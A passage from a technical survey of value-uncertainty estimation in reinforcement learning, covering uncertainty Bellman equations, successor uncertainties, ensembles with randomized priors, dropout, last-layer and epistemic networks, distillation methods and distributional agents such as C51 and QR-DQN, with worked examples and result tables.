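The extra output slowed training by only about 10%. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the 150-step version reached around 3,000 points after 500 million frames. But these scores are averages of three runs per game, taken at the best evaluation during training, which inflates the scores of unstable agents. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the agent with the bonus still used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration and the new agents did not. Atari games also violate the theorem's assumptions, because states recur and the policy keeps changing, so $u$ is no longer a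 guaranteed bound.

Agents that plan with a learned model face the same problem, because the model's errors accumulate over the planned steps. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2025) extends the search used by AlphaZero-style agents to account for this uncertainty.

### Why the bound can be loose

*Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that the exact bound is too loose in most cases, so the deep agent uses a tuned constant instead. One cause is that the bound uses $Q_{\max}$. Suppose an action has led to each of two states 50 times, and the agent knows these states are worth 5 and 6. Its remaining uncertainty about the transition probability contributes a variance of about 0.0024 to the action's value. If $Q_{\max}$ is 10, the formula for $\nu$ gives about 0.97, which is about 400 times as much. A later equation by Zhou, Li and Wang (2020) avoids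 this by replacing $Q_{\max}$ with the agent's estimates of the next values.

The other cause is the step that replaces the variance of an average with the average of the variances. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with a known probability of one half each, and there is no discounting. The agent's beliefs about the two states' values are independent, with equal means and a variance of 4 each. The action's value is the average of these two values, so its variance is 2 because the errors partly cancel, but both uncertainty equations give 4.

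Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found the local term that makes the equation exact. Write $V(s)$ for the value of a state under the policy in one plausible environment, and $\bar V(s)$ for its average over all of them. The variance $U$ of the belief about $V$ then satisfies:

$$U(s) = \gamma^2\left(\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]\right]\right) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]$$

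The first variance is the spread of the average values over the next states, using the agent's average transition probabilities. The subtracted term is the spread of next-state values within a single environment, averaged over environments. That spread is randomness in where the agent lands, which the average of the next variances wrongly counts as ignorance. In the example, the first variance is 0 because A and B have the same average value, and the subtracted term is 2. The result is −2 + 4 = 2, the correct variance. (The local term is discounted here because the rewards are assumed known, so all uncertainty concerns the next state.)

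In the paper's small example, one next state has an uncertain value, with a variance of 25, and the agent expects to reach that state 65% of the time. The older equation adds a local term of 5.0, for a total variance of 21.3. The exact local term is −0.6, which gives the true variance of 15.7, so the older equation's result is about 36% too high. The two equations agree when the transitions and the policy are both deterministic, as in the three-step chain.

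The exact equation still requires that no state recurs and that beliefs about transitions from different states are independent. When these conditions fail, the negative local terms can produce a negative variance, so Luis and colleagues usually replace negative local terms with zero. When the conditions hold, this replacement gives a value between the true variance and the older bound.

### What the exact variance achieved in experiments

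Luis and colleagues had several agents maximise the average value plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and varied only how the agents estimated the variance. Each agent drew five environments from its belief. On Deep Sea, a grid with one treasure in the far corner, they ran 1,000 episodes with five seeds per grid size. The agent using the exact equation learned fastest and lost the least reward in total, ahead of the older equation and posterior sampling over environments. Deep Sea is deterministic, but the agent's prior allows random moves, so the two equations still differ. For this task, the team allowed local terms as low as −0.05 because this improved the results.

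A second task has seven connected rooms, where 5% of moves go astray and small rewards of 0.01 and 0.1 distract from a reward of 1 in the room farthest to the right. The agent can return to earlier states, so the theory does not strictly apply, but the exact equation still gave the lowest loss over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds. With neural networks, it also beat the older equation at all three noise levels on a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright. However, an agent that averaged its networks' estimates, with no exploration bonus, also did well on the pendulum task.

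In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), the same team (Luis, Bottero and colleagues) report that even the older local term, which is at least as large as the exact one, was typically around 0.001 in their neural-network agents, too small for a network to learn from reliably. They replaced it with the disagreement between several Q-networks about the current action. But this disagreement already includes uncertainty about later steps, so passing it back to earlier steps counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the three-step chain, using the value variances 2.62, 3.24 and 4 as local terms would give the first step a variance of 7.87, three times the correct figure.

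This deliberately inflated estimate worked well for exploration. On six control tasks with rare rewards and a cost for each movement, the agent did best on four and had the best overall score, with five seeds per task. In offline learning, the agent subtracts the standard deviation instead of adding it. The offline tests covered 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, again with five seeds, and used either one or two Q-networks for each learned model of the environment. With two, the agent takes the lower estimate, which also makes it more cautious.

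| Estimate of uncertainty | Average score, one Q-network per model | Average score, two per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Disagreement between networks | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Disagreement passed back through the equation | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Passing the disagreement back helps a lot when each model has one network, but not when it has two. All the agents multiplied their standard deviation by the same factor, so the propagated estimate also produced a larger penalty. Some of the gain in the first column may come from the size of that penalty, which could have been tested by running plain disagreement with a larger factor. Luis and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strong when combined with the second network.

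### Successor uncertainties

A correct variance for every Q-value does not guarantee good exploration, because it leaves out how the errors are related. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proved that passing variances back from later steps to earlier ones is neither sufficient nor necessary for Thompson sampling. In the paper's example, the agent must move up $L$ times in a row to reach the only reward, and any move down ends the episode. The action that moves the agent up is set at random for each state.

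An agent that has not yet found the reward has no reason to prefer either button. If it draws the values of all actions independently from symmetric beliefs with equal means, the correct button gets the higher value half the time in each state, however wide the beliefs are. The chance of reaching the reward is therefore at most $2^{-L}$ per episode. For $L = 20$, that is about one in a million, no better than pressing buttons at random. High initial values could break the tie, but Janz and colleagues note that in a neural network these values can fade even for actions the agent has never tried.

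Propagating uncertainty is not necessary either, because Thompson sampling uses only the ranking of the drawn values. Multiplying every drawn Q-value by ten would make all the variances a hundred times too large but leave the agent's behavior unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to optimistic agents, which need an accurate standard deviation.

Their alternative draws all Q-values together. It describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $w$. The agent also learns the successor features $\psi(s,a)$, the discounted total of each feature it expects to meet from that point on under its policy. The Q-value is then:

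$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$$

The agent keeps a Gaussian belief about $w$ with covariance $\Sigma_w$. The variance of a Q-value is $\psi^\top\Sigma_w\psi$, and a single draw of $w$ determines every Q-value. In the three-step chain, suppose each step has its own feature, so that the weights are the three rewards. The successor features of the first step are then 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Only the third weight is uncertain, with a variance of 4, so the first value has a variance of 0.81² × 4 = 2.62, as before. But now the values are also correlated. A draw in which the last reward is high raises the value of every step towards it, so the agent follows the whole path.

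This agent solved trees at sizes where the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method, needed about 25 times as much computation for similar results. The random buttons matter because when the same button always means "up", a network with one neuron that ignores the state can solve a tree of any size in a median of one episode. Older benchmarks without random buttons are therefore poor tests of exploration.

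On 49 Atari games, successor uncertainties had a median score of 2.09 times the human level, against 1.60 for Bootstrapped DQN and 1.07 for the uncertainty Bellman equation. The successor uncertainties results come from three seeds and the other scores from earlier publications, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gap. On Montezuma's Revenge, successor uncertainties scored zero, while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499. The method also treats the observed transition frequencies as exact and derives all its uncertainty from rewards, so it can be overconfident when those frequencies are poor estimates of where actions lead.

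### Epistemic Bellman Operators

Many deep agents handle a full distribution over Q-values by alternating two steps. They infer a belief from the data and the current targets, then use that belief as the new distribution of targets. It was unclear whether this process converges. Fellows and colleagues had shown what the posterior over backups converges to with unlimited data, but an agent's data is always finite.

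Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, treat one round of the process as an operator on distributions. It draws a complete table of Q-values from the current distribution $P$, applies an ordinary backup $B$ to the whole table and adds random noise $\epsilon$, which represents local uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{B}P = \text{the distribution of } B(Q) + \epsilon, \quad \text{where } Q \sim P$$

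Van der Vaart and colleagues proved that repeating this update on a fixed dataset leads to the same final distribution from any starting point, provided that the noise is independent of $Q$ and the backup brings any two $Q$ tables closer by a factor of $\gamma$. The proof pairs draws from two starting distributions and adds the same noise to both draws in each pair, so the noise cancels in their difference and the backup shrinks what remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance between the two distributions falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. In a test with one state and two actions, they observed almost exactly the predicted rate.

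For a fixed policy and noise with mean zero, the final mean is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. The final covariance $\Sigma_Q$ satisfies:

$$\Sigma_Q = \gamma^2\,T\,\Sigma_Q\,T^\top + \Sigma_\epsilon$$

where $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state and action to the next. This is a version of the uncertainty Bellman equation that also keeps the covariances. It gives 2.62 for the three-step chain and the correct 2 for the action that leads to A or B. For the endless loop, however, it gives 5.3 instead of 100, because the operator adds fresh noise in every round although the agent's error about the reward stays the same. Convergence therefore does not mean that the final distribution has the right width.

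Under this framework, an agent would ideally average over all possible targets according to its belief. Practical algorithms approximate this operator in different ways. Bootstrapped DQN uses a handful of networks, each of which learns from its own target network. Epistemic value estimation, a method by Schmitt and colleagues, keeps a bell curve over one network's parameters and draws one set of targets from it for each update. Only the ensemble can represent a belief with several separate peaks, because a bell curve has just one.

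The convergence proof also covers backups that take the maximum over actions, but the guarantee about the mean does not. If an agent uses the same sampled table of Q-values both to choose the next action and to value it, the final mean is too high. Van der Vaart and colleagues propose using an independent sample for each.

The idea was also tested in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. The modified version allows larger changes when five value networks agree. In 17 small environments with 20 seeds each, it beat every fixed limit in three and roughly matched the best fixed limit in most others. This shows that disagreement between networks can help set the size of an update, but it is weak evidence about exploration because none of the agents solved Deep Sea reliably.

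## Representing value uncertainty with neural networks

With a neural network, the natural belief to keep is one over the network's weights $\theta$, because each setting of the weights gives a complete set of Q-values. Bayes' rule defines this posterior given the data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The spread of a Q-value across likely settings of the weights would then be its value uncertainty. But the integral runs over every weight at once, so trying just ten values per weight would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations for a network with a thousand weights, and deep networks have millions or billions.

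*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) describes two standard ways to approximate the posterior over a network's weights. Variational inference looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, but the result can be too coarse. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates samples of the posterior by moving through the space of weights step by step, which can be too slow. More computation would not make it easy to choose a sensible prior for millions of weights that mean nothing individually, nor would it settle the debate among researchers over which likelihood suits model-free agents.

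A careless approximation can also lose the uncertainty altogether. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved this for a common use of variational inference. Suppose a state always leads, without reward, to a next state whose value has mean 10 and variance 16, and there is no discounting. The agent fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to the first state's value by minimising the expected squared difference between a draw from this distribution and an independent draw from its belief about the next state's value. This expected squared difference is $(\mu-10)^2+\sigma^2+16$, which is smallest when $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=0$. The agent therefore becomes certain that the first state is worth 10, although its belief about that state's value should also have variance 16.

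### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the posterior with a handful of Q-networks, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to their number. The agent measures its uncertainty by the variance of their estimates, or picks one network at random and acts on its estimates, as Bootstrapped DQN does.

The networks can differ for two reasons. Networks that start from different random weights usually learn different solutions, which fit the data about equally well but produce different outputs for unfamiliar inputs. The agent can also train each network on its own resampled version of the data, a technique called the bootstrap. The classic bootstrap draws as many records as the dataset contains, with replacement. Osband and colleagues instead include each observed step in each network's data with a probability of 50%.

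Training networks from different starting weights reveals where data is missing, but not whether the existing data is enough. The first section compared two coins, one with a single head in two tosses and the other with 1,000 heads in 2,000. Networks that fit all the data perfectly estimate 0.5 for both coins, so they agree as closely on the first as on the second. If each network trains on resampled data instead, its estimate for the first coin is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which tosses it gets. But if both tosses had been heads, every resampled dataset would contain only heads, and all the networks would estimate 1, with no sign of uncertainty. Similarly, an agent that has never received a reward has only zeros to resample, so its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited.

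### Randomized prior functions

Osband and colleagues keep the networks apart by adding a second network with fixed random weights to each one. The $k$th estimate is $Q_k = f_k + p_k$, where training changes $f_k$ but never $p_k$. Since the sum has to fit the data, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$ in familiar states, and the estimates agree there. In unfamiliar states nothing forces $f_k$ to do so, and the disagreement survives. Each sum also supplies its own targets:

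$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(f_k^- + p_k\right)(s',a')$$

where $f_k^-$ is the target copy of $f_k$. An optimistic guess about an unvisited state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it, and some network in the ensemble will usually consider the trip worthwhile.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure is exact. Osband and colleagues proved that each sum is a draw from the true posterior if $p_k$ is a draw from the prior, the agent adds noise of the right size to the training data, and a penalty keeps $f_k$ small. For a single unknown average with prior variance $\lambda$ and observation noise $\sigma^2$, the estimate after $n$ observations is:

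$$Q_k = \frac{c}{n+c}\,p_k + \frac{n}{n+c}\,\bar{y}_k, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the average of the $k$th network's noisy copy of the data. For the coins, a prior variance of 1/12 matches the uniform prior and the noise variance is 1/4, so $c$ is 3. After two tosses, each estimate is 60% prior and 40% data. After 2,000 tosses, the prior's share is 0.15%.

| Standard deviation of the estimates | No tosses | 1 head in 2 | 1,000 heads in 2,000 |
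|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief (Beta distribution) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| Different starting values only | That of the starting values | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled data (classic bootstrap) | That of the starting values | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Random prior and noisy data | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.011 |

Deep networks are not linear, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. The paper introduced the Deep Sea treasure hunt and used it to compare ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows, with five seeds and at most 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles beat $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, but only the one with added prior networks solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the number of rows, whereas random exploration needs twice as many episodes for each added row.

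Another version pulled each network's weights towards random starting values. In a linear model this is equivalent to adding a prior function, but with neural networks it hardly helped. Osband and colleagues suggest that penalizing so many weights does little to constrain the few outputs that matter. The added prior was also the only method to earn any positive reward on a task where the agent must swing up a pole and balance it on a cart.

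The method still requires as much computation as an ensemble. It also needs a suitable scale for the random functions, because the networks barely differ if the functions are too small and need a lot of data to cancel them if they are too large. Which kinds of random function suit which tasks was left open.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, originally to prevent overfitting. To represent a belief with dropout, the agent keeps switching units off after training and treats the spread of the outputs over several passes as its uncertainty. This takes little compute because it needs only one network.

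Osband and colleagues judged dropout unsuitable for representing value uncertainty because the spread of the network's outputs need not shrink as data accumulates. They proved that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, because the dropout rate is fixed in advance and training minimises an average over the records, which duplication does not affect.

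In the coin example, suppose the network has one weight per coin and keeps each weight with a probability of 90%. The best weight is 0.5 for both coins, so the output is 0.5 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.15 for both coins, which is too low for the first and 13 times too high for the second. For a coin that has landed tails on its only toss, the best weight is 0, so the output is always 0 and the estimated uncertainty is also 0.

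The team called its result somewhat contrived because real data does not arrive as exact copies. A later variant learns the dropout rate from the data, which improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly. In practice, dropout also did poorly on Deep Sea.

### A belief over the last layer

A deep Q-network's last layer is linear: $Q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ are the features from the last hidden layer. An agent that treats the features as fixed can use the exact formulas of Bayesian linear regression for $w_a$. With a prior of mean zero and variance $\lambda$ for each weight, noise variance $\sigma^2$, and targets $y_i$ for the states $s_i$ in which it took action $a$, the posterior has covariance $\Sigma_a$ and mean $\bar{w}_a$:

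$$\Sigma_a = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar{w}_a = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma_a \sum_i \phi(s_i)\,y_i$$

The uncertainty about the Q-value is $\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\phi(s)$, which O'Donoghue and colleagues used as a local variance. With 512 features, each $\Sigma_a$ has about 262,000 entries, whereas a full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion.

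The weakness is that the features themselves are uncertain. Suppose the agent has seen 100 states with features (1, 0), and both the noise and the prior have a variance of 1. The variance is then about 0.01 for such states and still 1 for a state with features (0, 1). If training has never required the network to distinguish a locked door from a wall, it may give both the features (1, 0). The variance for the door will then also be about 0.01, even though the agent has never tried it. The formula alone also omits uncertainty about later steps.

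*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) discusses a case in which the features stay fixed during training. If a very wide network starts from random weights and only its last layer is trained, the result is a draw from an exact posterior. However, the earlier layers remain random, so they never learn useful features.

### Epistemic neural networks

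An epistemic neural network takes a random index $z$ as an extra input and outputs $Q(s,a,z)$. For a fixed $z$, it acts as one complete Q-function. The spread of the outputs across values of $z$ represents the uncertainty.

Most of the methods so far fit this description. In an ensemble, $z$ is the index of the network. In dropout, $z$ lists the units to switch off. For the last-layer belief, $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables and the output is $\phi(s)^\top(\bar{w}_a + Lz)$, with $L$ chosen so that $LL^\top = \Sigma_a$.

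The general form also allows designs that need less computation. For example, a large network can compute the features once, and a small additional network can combine them with $z$, so that each further sample requires only a pass through the small network. In training, the agent draws several indices per update and reduces the average error over them. But if all indices share the same targets, the network can fit the data perfectly while ignoring $z$, in which case the samples are identical and represent no uncertainty. The design therefore needs something that makes the outputs depend on $z$, such as a fixed random prior function that takes $z$ as an input.

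### Epistemic value estimation

Epistemic value estimation, a method by Schmitt and colleagues, keeps a belief over all the weights of a single network. It treats the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution of returns, which gives the data a likelihood. According to a statistical theorem, with enough data and under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. This distribution is narrow in directions where small changes to the weights would make the data much less likely. Neural networks do not meet all the conditions, so the theorem motivates using this shape for the posterior but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

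To save memory, the agent keeps one number per weight, $F_i$, a running average of the squared gradient of the prediction error. It draws a plausible network by adding noise to each weight:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{n\,\omega\,F_i}}$$

where $z_i$ is a standard normal number, $n$ counts the observed steps and $\omega$ is a tuned constant. With $n = 100$ and $\omega = 1$, a weight with an average squared gradient of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the average is 0.01, the standard deviation is 1, because the data says little about that weight. The agent follows one sampled network for a whole episode. The spread of a Q-value across many samples measures its uncertainty.

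The only extra computation is one gradient calculation per update. On Bsuite, a collection of 468 small tasks, each run with 30 seeds, the agent matched an ensemble of 20 networks with randomized priors while using a twentieth of the parameters. On a Deep Sea grid with 30 rows, it found the treasure in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes, while the deep Q-network failed.

An approximation that keeps one number per weight ignores correlations between the errors in different weights. Suppose the value of a familiar state is $w_1 + w_2$ and that of an unfamiliar state is $w_1 - w_2$. A hundred observations of the first state with a noise variance of 1 reduce the variance of the sum to 0.01 but give no information about the difference. The approximation gives both a variance of 0.02, so the agent assigns low uncertainty to the value of a state it has never seen.

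The method is also sensitive to the type of unit in the network. Performance fell dramatically with standard rectified linear units, which output zero for all negative inputs and so have zero gradient there. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that these zero gradients spoil the estimate of the posterior. They instead used "leaky" units, which have a small slope for negative inputs. This change made no difference to the ordinary deep Q-network.

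### Contextual similarity distillation

Some methods train one network to predict how much an ensemble would disagree. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how strongly a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. In ordinary networks, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As layer width approaches infinity, the kernel becomes fixed and the outcome of training has an exact formula.

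Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, start from the variance of an infinite ensemble of such networks, each with a suitable random function added to it. For a query $x$ and training inputs $X$, the variance is:

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the data. For example, if the only training input has a kernel value of 0.8 with the test input, and each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the variance at the test input is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With a million training inputs, the matrix to invert has a trillion entries.

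The second term equals what a wide network would output at $x$ after training on labels equal to each training input's similarity to $x$, so a trained network can replace the inversion. Training a separate network for every query would be impractical, so the team gives one network the query as a second input and trains it on many pairs of inputs and queries. A single pass then gives the estimated variance. The result is no longer exact, because the team computes the similarities from the last layer's gradients only and the network has to generalise to queries it was not trained on.

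The team tested the method on image classifiers trained on one of four datasets of letters, digits or clothing. The score is the chance that the method assigns higher uncertainty to a distorted image, or one from another dataset, than to a familiar image, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Score, average over 10 seeds |
|---|---|
| Bell curve around the trained weights (Laplace approximation) | 81.4% |
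| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 83.2% |
| Dropout | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 94.0% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6% |
| The same, with altered training images as extra queries | 98.2% |

Random network distillation trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the remaining error as a measure of novelty. The score measures only whether images are ranked correctly, so it provides little evidence about whether the size of the uncertainty is right. In a sparse-reward 3D maze with three levels of difficulty, contextual similarity distillation was the only method to find the goal at every level with all ten seeds. Its uncertainty estimate was added to the reward as a bonus because it covers only local uncertainty.

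### Universal value-function uncertainties

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, turn random network distillation into a measure of value uncertainty. The method begins with a fixed random network $g$ and treats its outputs as if they were the Q-values of some task. The matching reward follows from the Bellman equation:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

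where $a'$ is the action that the policy under study takes in $s'$. A second network, $u$, then learns Q-values for this synthetic reward from the recorded states and actions. Its target is $r_g + \gamma\,u(s',a')$. The uncertainty is the squared gap, $(u(s,a) - g(s,a))^2$.

Since $g$ solves the made-up task by construction, $u$ can recover it wherever the data determines the answer. Subtracting $g(s,a)$ from the target shows what happens elsewhere. The gap $e = u - g$ follows the backup

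$$e(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma\, e(s',a')$$

No value remains at the end of an episode, so the gap there is zero, and backups carry this zero to all earlier steps. If the policy takes an action missing from the data, the gap for that action stays at its random initial value, and backups carry that value back instead.

In the paper's example, an agent has walked along a chain of states using only action $a$. The question is how uncertain it should be about a policy that switches to the untried action $b$ in the third state. The discount factor is 0.7, and the numbers below are one possible draw for tables $g$ and $u$.

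| | First state, action $a$ | Second state, action $a$ | Third state, action $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value $g$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic reward | 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64 | −0.2 − 0.7 × 1.0 = −0.9 | No data |
| Learned value $u$ | 0.64 − 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.108 | −0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.76 | 0.2 (starting value) |
| Squared gap | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Both $u$ and $g$ satisfy every Bellman equation the data provides, but they differ because the data does not determine the value of $b$. The agent has tried $a$ in the first two states and has no local uncertainty about it, but the squared gap there still reflects the unknown action ahead. If the policy had kept choosing $a$ until the end of the chain, $u$ would have matched $g$ in every state the policy visited.

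One pair of tables can agree by chance, so the method averages over many pairs. If all starting values are independent with a variance of 1, the gap for $b$ has a variance of 2, since both $u$ and $g$ are random. Half the expected squared gap is then 1 for $b$, 0.49 for the second state and 0.24 for the first. An ensemble of Q-tables with random starting values would have exactly these variances.

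Zanger and colleagues proved that the same holds for infinitely wide networks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(u-g)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}[Q]$$

where the variance is taken over an ensemble of Q-networks with random starting weights. In practice $u$ and $g$ have many outputs, called heads, that share their hidden layers. In the infinite limit, $M$ heads estimate the variance exactly as well as $M+1$ separate networks do. The typical error of such an estimate is $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 6% for 512 heads and 38% for an ensemble of 15. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and infinitely small training steps on all the data at once. It also needs a condition on the kernel that ensures convergence.

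"Universal" means that the networks take an extra input that specifies which policy or task to consider. The team tested this on an offline problem in which the agent must open a door of a given color. The grid has four doors. Opening the correct one earns 1 point and moves the agent to a random place. Episodes last 50 steps. The policy that collected the data was competent when the target door was on the south or west wall, but acted on a fixed random network's values when the target was on the north or east wall.

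Before each episode, the agent may reject four of the six possible colors, and then has to attempt one of the remaining two. It rejects the four with the highest uncertainty at the start. Almost every combination of grid and color appears somewhere in the data, so the agent cannot tell from novelty alone which tasks it has never seen done well. The table shows the average score on three sizes of grid.

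| How the agent chose which tasks to reject | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| The same, with a correction for untried actions | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 with randomized priors | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with randomized priors | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with randomized priors | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
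| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

The new method matched the ensemble of 35 while training only one network $u$, with 512 heads, to measure uncertainty. On the largest grid, its lead is within the 90% confidence intervals. Plain random network distillation did worse than chance. Zanger and colleagues explain that the usual procedure calculates the novelty bonus only for recorded actions, so untried actions never add to the total. All scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best policy found during training. The networks were 512 units wide, which suggests the method does not need anything close to infinite width, at least on this task.

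### Ensemble variance is not a posterior

A method that matches an ensemble can only be as good as that ensemble. He and colleagues explain why the variance of an ordinary ensemble differs from that of a Bayesian posterior, even with infinitely many, infinitely wide networks. The kernel $\kappa$ describes how the outputs vary across random starting weights, and the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ describes how training on one input changes the outputs for others. In a Bayesian posterior, a single kernel would play both roles. But $\kappa$ equals only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$, so the networks' initial outputs vary less than they would if $\Theta$ played both roles.

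In an example with one training input and one query, $\kappa$ is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and the corresponding values of $\Theta$ are 2 and 0.8. Training then changes the output at the query by subtracting 0.8/2 = 0.4 times the starting error at the training input.

| | Variance at the query |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² × 1 = 0.76 |
| Posterior with prior $\kappa$ | 1 − 0.5² / 1 = 0.75 |
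| Posterior with prior $\Theta$ | 2 − 0.8² / 2 = 1.68 |

The ensemble matches neither posterior. Bobby He and colleagues added a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variation. This function is built from the gradients of the earlier layers. They proved that the modified ensemble becomes an exact posterior with prior $\Theta$ in the infinite limit, and that it is more cautious than an ordinary ensemble. Contextual similarity distillation aims to estimate the variance of this modified ensemble, whereas universal value-function uncertainties reproduce the variance of an ordinary one.

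Random network distillation can be corrected in a similar way. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, at infinite width, half its expected squared error also equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble. With a specially constructed target network, the errors are instead draws from the exact posterior. In a test with ten training points, the discrepancies shrank as the networks grew wider. It is still unknown whether these results hold for networks of ordinary width, which learn new features during training.

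The variance formula for universal value-function uncertainties also contains no rewards, so the variance is the same however noisy the rewards are. It depends on which states and actions are in the data. If an agent plays a slot machine once and the episode ends, $u$ can match $g$ perfectly, leaving a gap of zero, although one play is too few to estimate the average payout well. Ensembles whose members differ only in their starting weights have the same limitation, which resampling or noisy targets can address. The door task does not test for this limitation, because the correct door always gives a reward of 1.

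## Telling randomness apart from ignorance

A distributional reinforcement learning agent learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. For a slot machine, this distribution shows how much the payouts vary, but not how well the agent knows their average. To measure both, researchers combine return distributions with ensembles.

### How C51 and QR-DQN learn a return distribution

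Write $Z(s,a)$ for the random return from an action, so that its mean is the Q-value. The return distribution satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. To form a target, the agent takes the distribution for the next state, shrinks it by $\gamma$ and shifts it by the reward. As in Q-learning, $a'$ is the next action with the highest mean.

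Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the C51 agent. It represents a distribution by fixed, evenly spaced returns called atoms (51 of them, hence the name), and its network outputs a probability for each. After the shrinking and shifting, the target's atoms no longer line up with the fixed ones. The agent therefore splits the probability of each moved atom between its two nearest neighbours. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the new probability of atom $z_i$ as:

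$$p_i = \sum_j \left[1 - \frac{\left|\,r+\gamma z_j - z_i\right|}{\Delta z}\right]_0^1 p_j(s',a')$$

where $\Delta z$ is the spacing and the brackets limit the result to between 0 and 1. With atoms at 0, 1, 2 and so on, a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the atom at 3 moves to 3.7. It then gives 30% of its probability to atom 3 and 70% to atom 4. Training reduces the mismatch between the network's probabilities and this target. The designer has to choose the range of atoms in advance, and the agent moves any return outside it to the nearest end.

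QR-DQN reverses the arrangement. In this agent, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) developed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, all $N$ atoms have the same probability and the network learns their locations $\theta_i$. Each location estimates a quantile, the value below which a given share $\tau_i$ of returns falls. With two atoms, the shares are 25% and 75%. For a target $y = r + \gamma z'$, where $z'$ is one of the atoms for the next state, the basic update is:

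$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\left(\tau_i - \mathbb{1}[\,y < \theta_i\,]\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the target is below the current location and 0 otherwise. At $\tau_i = 0.9$, a target above the location raises the location by $0.9\alpha$, and a target below lowers it by $0.1\alpha$. The two effects balance when nine in ten targets are below the location.

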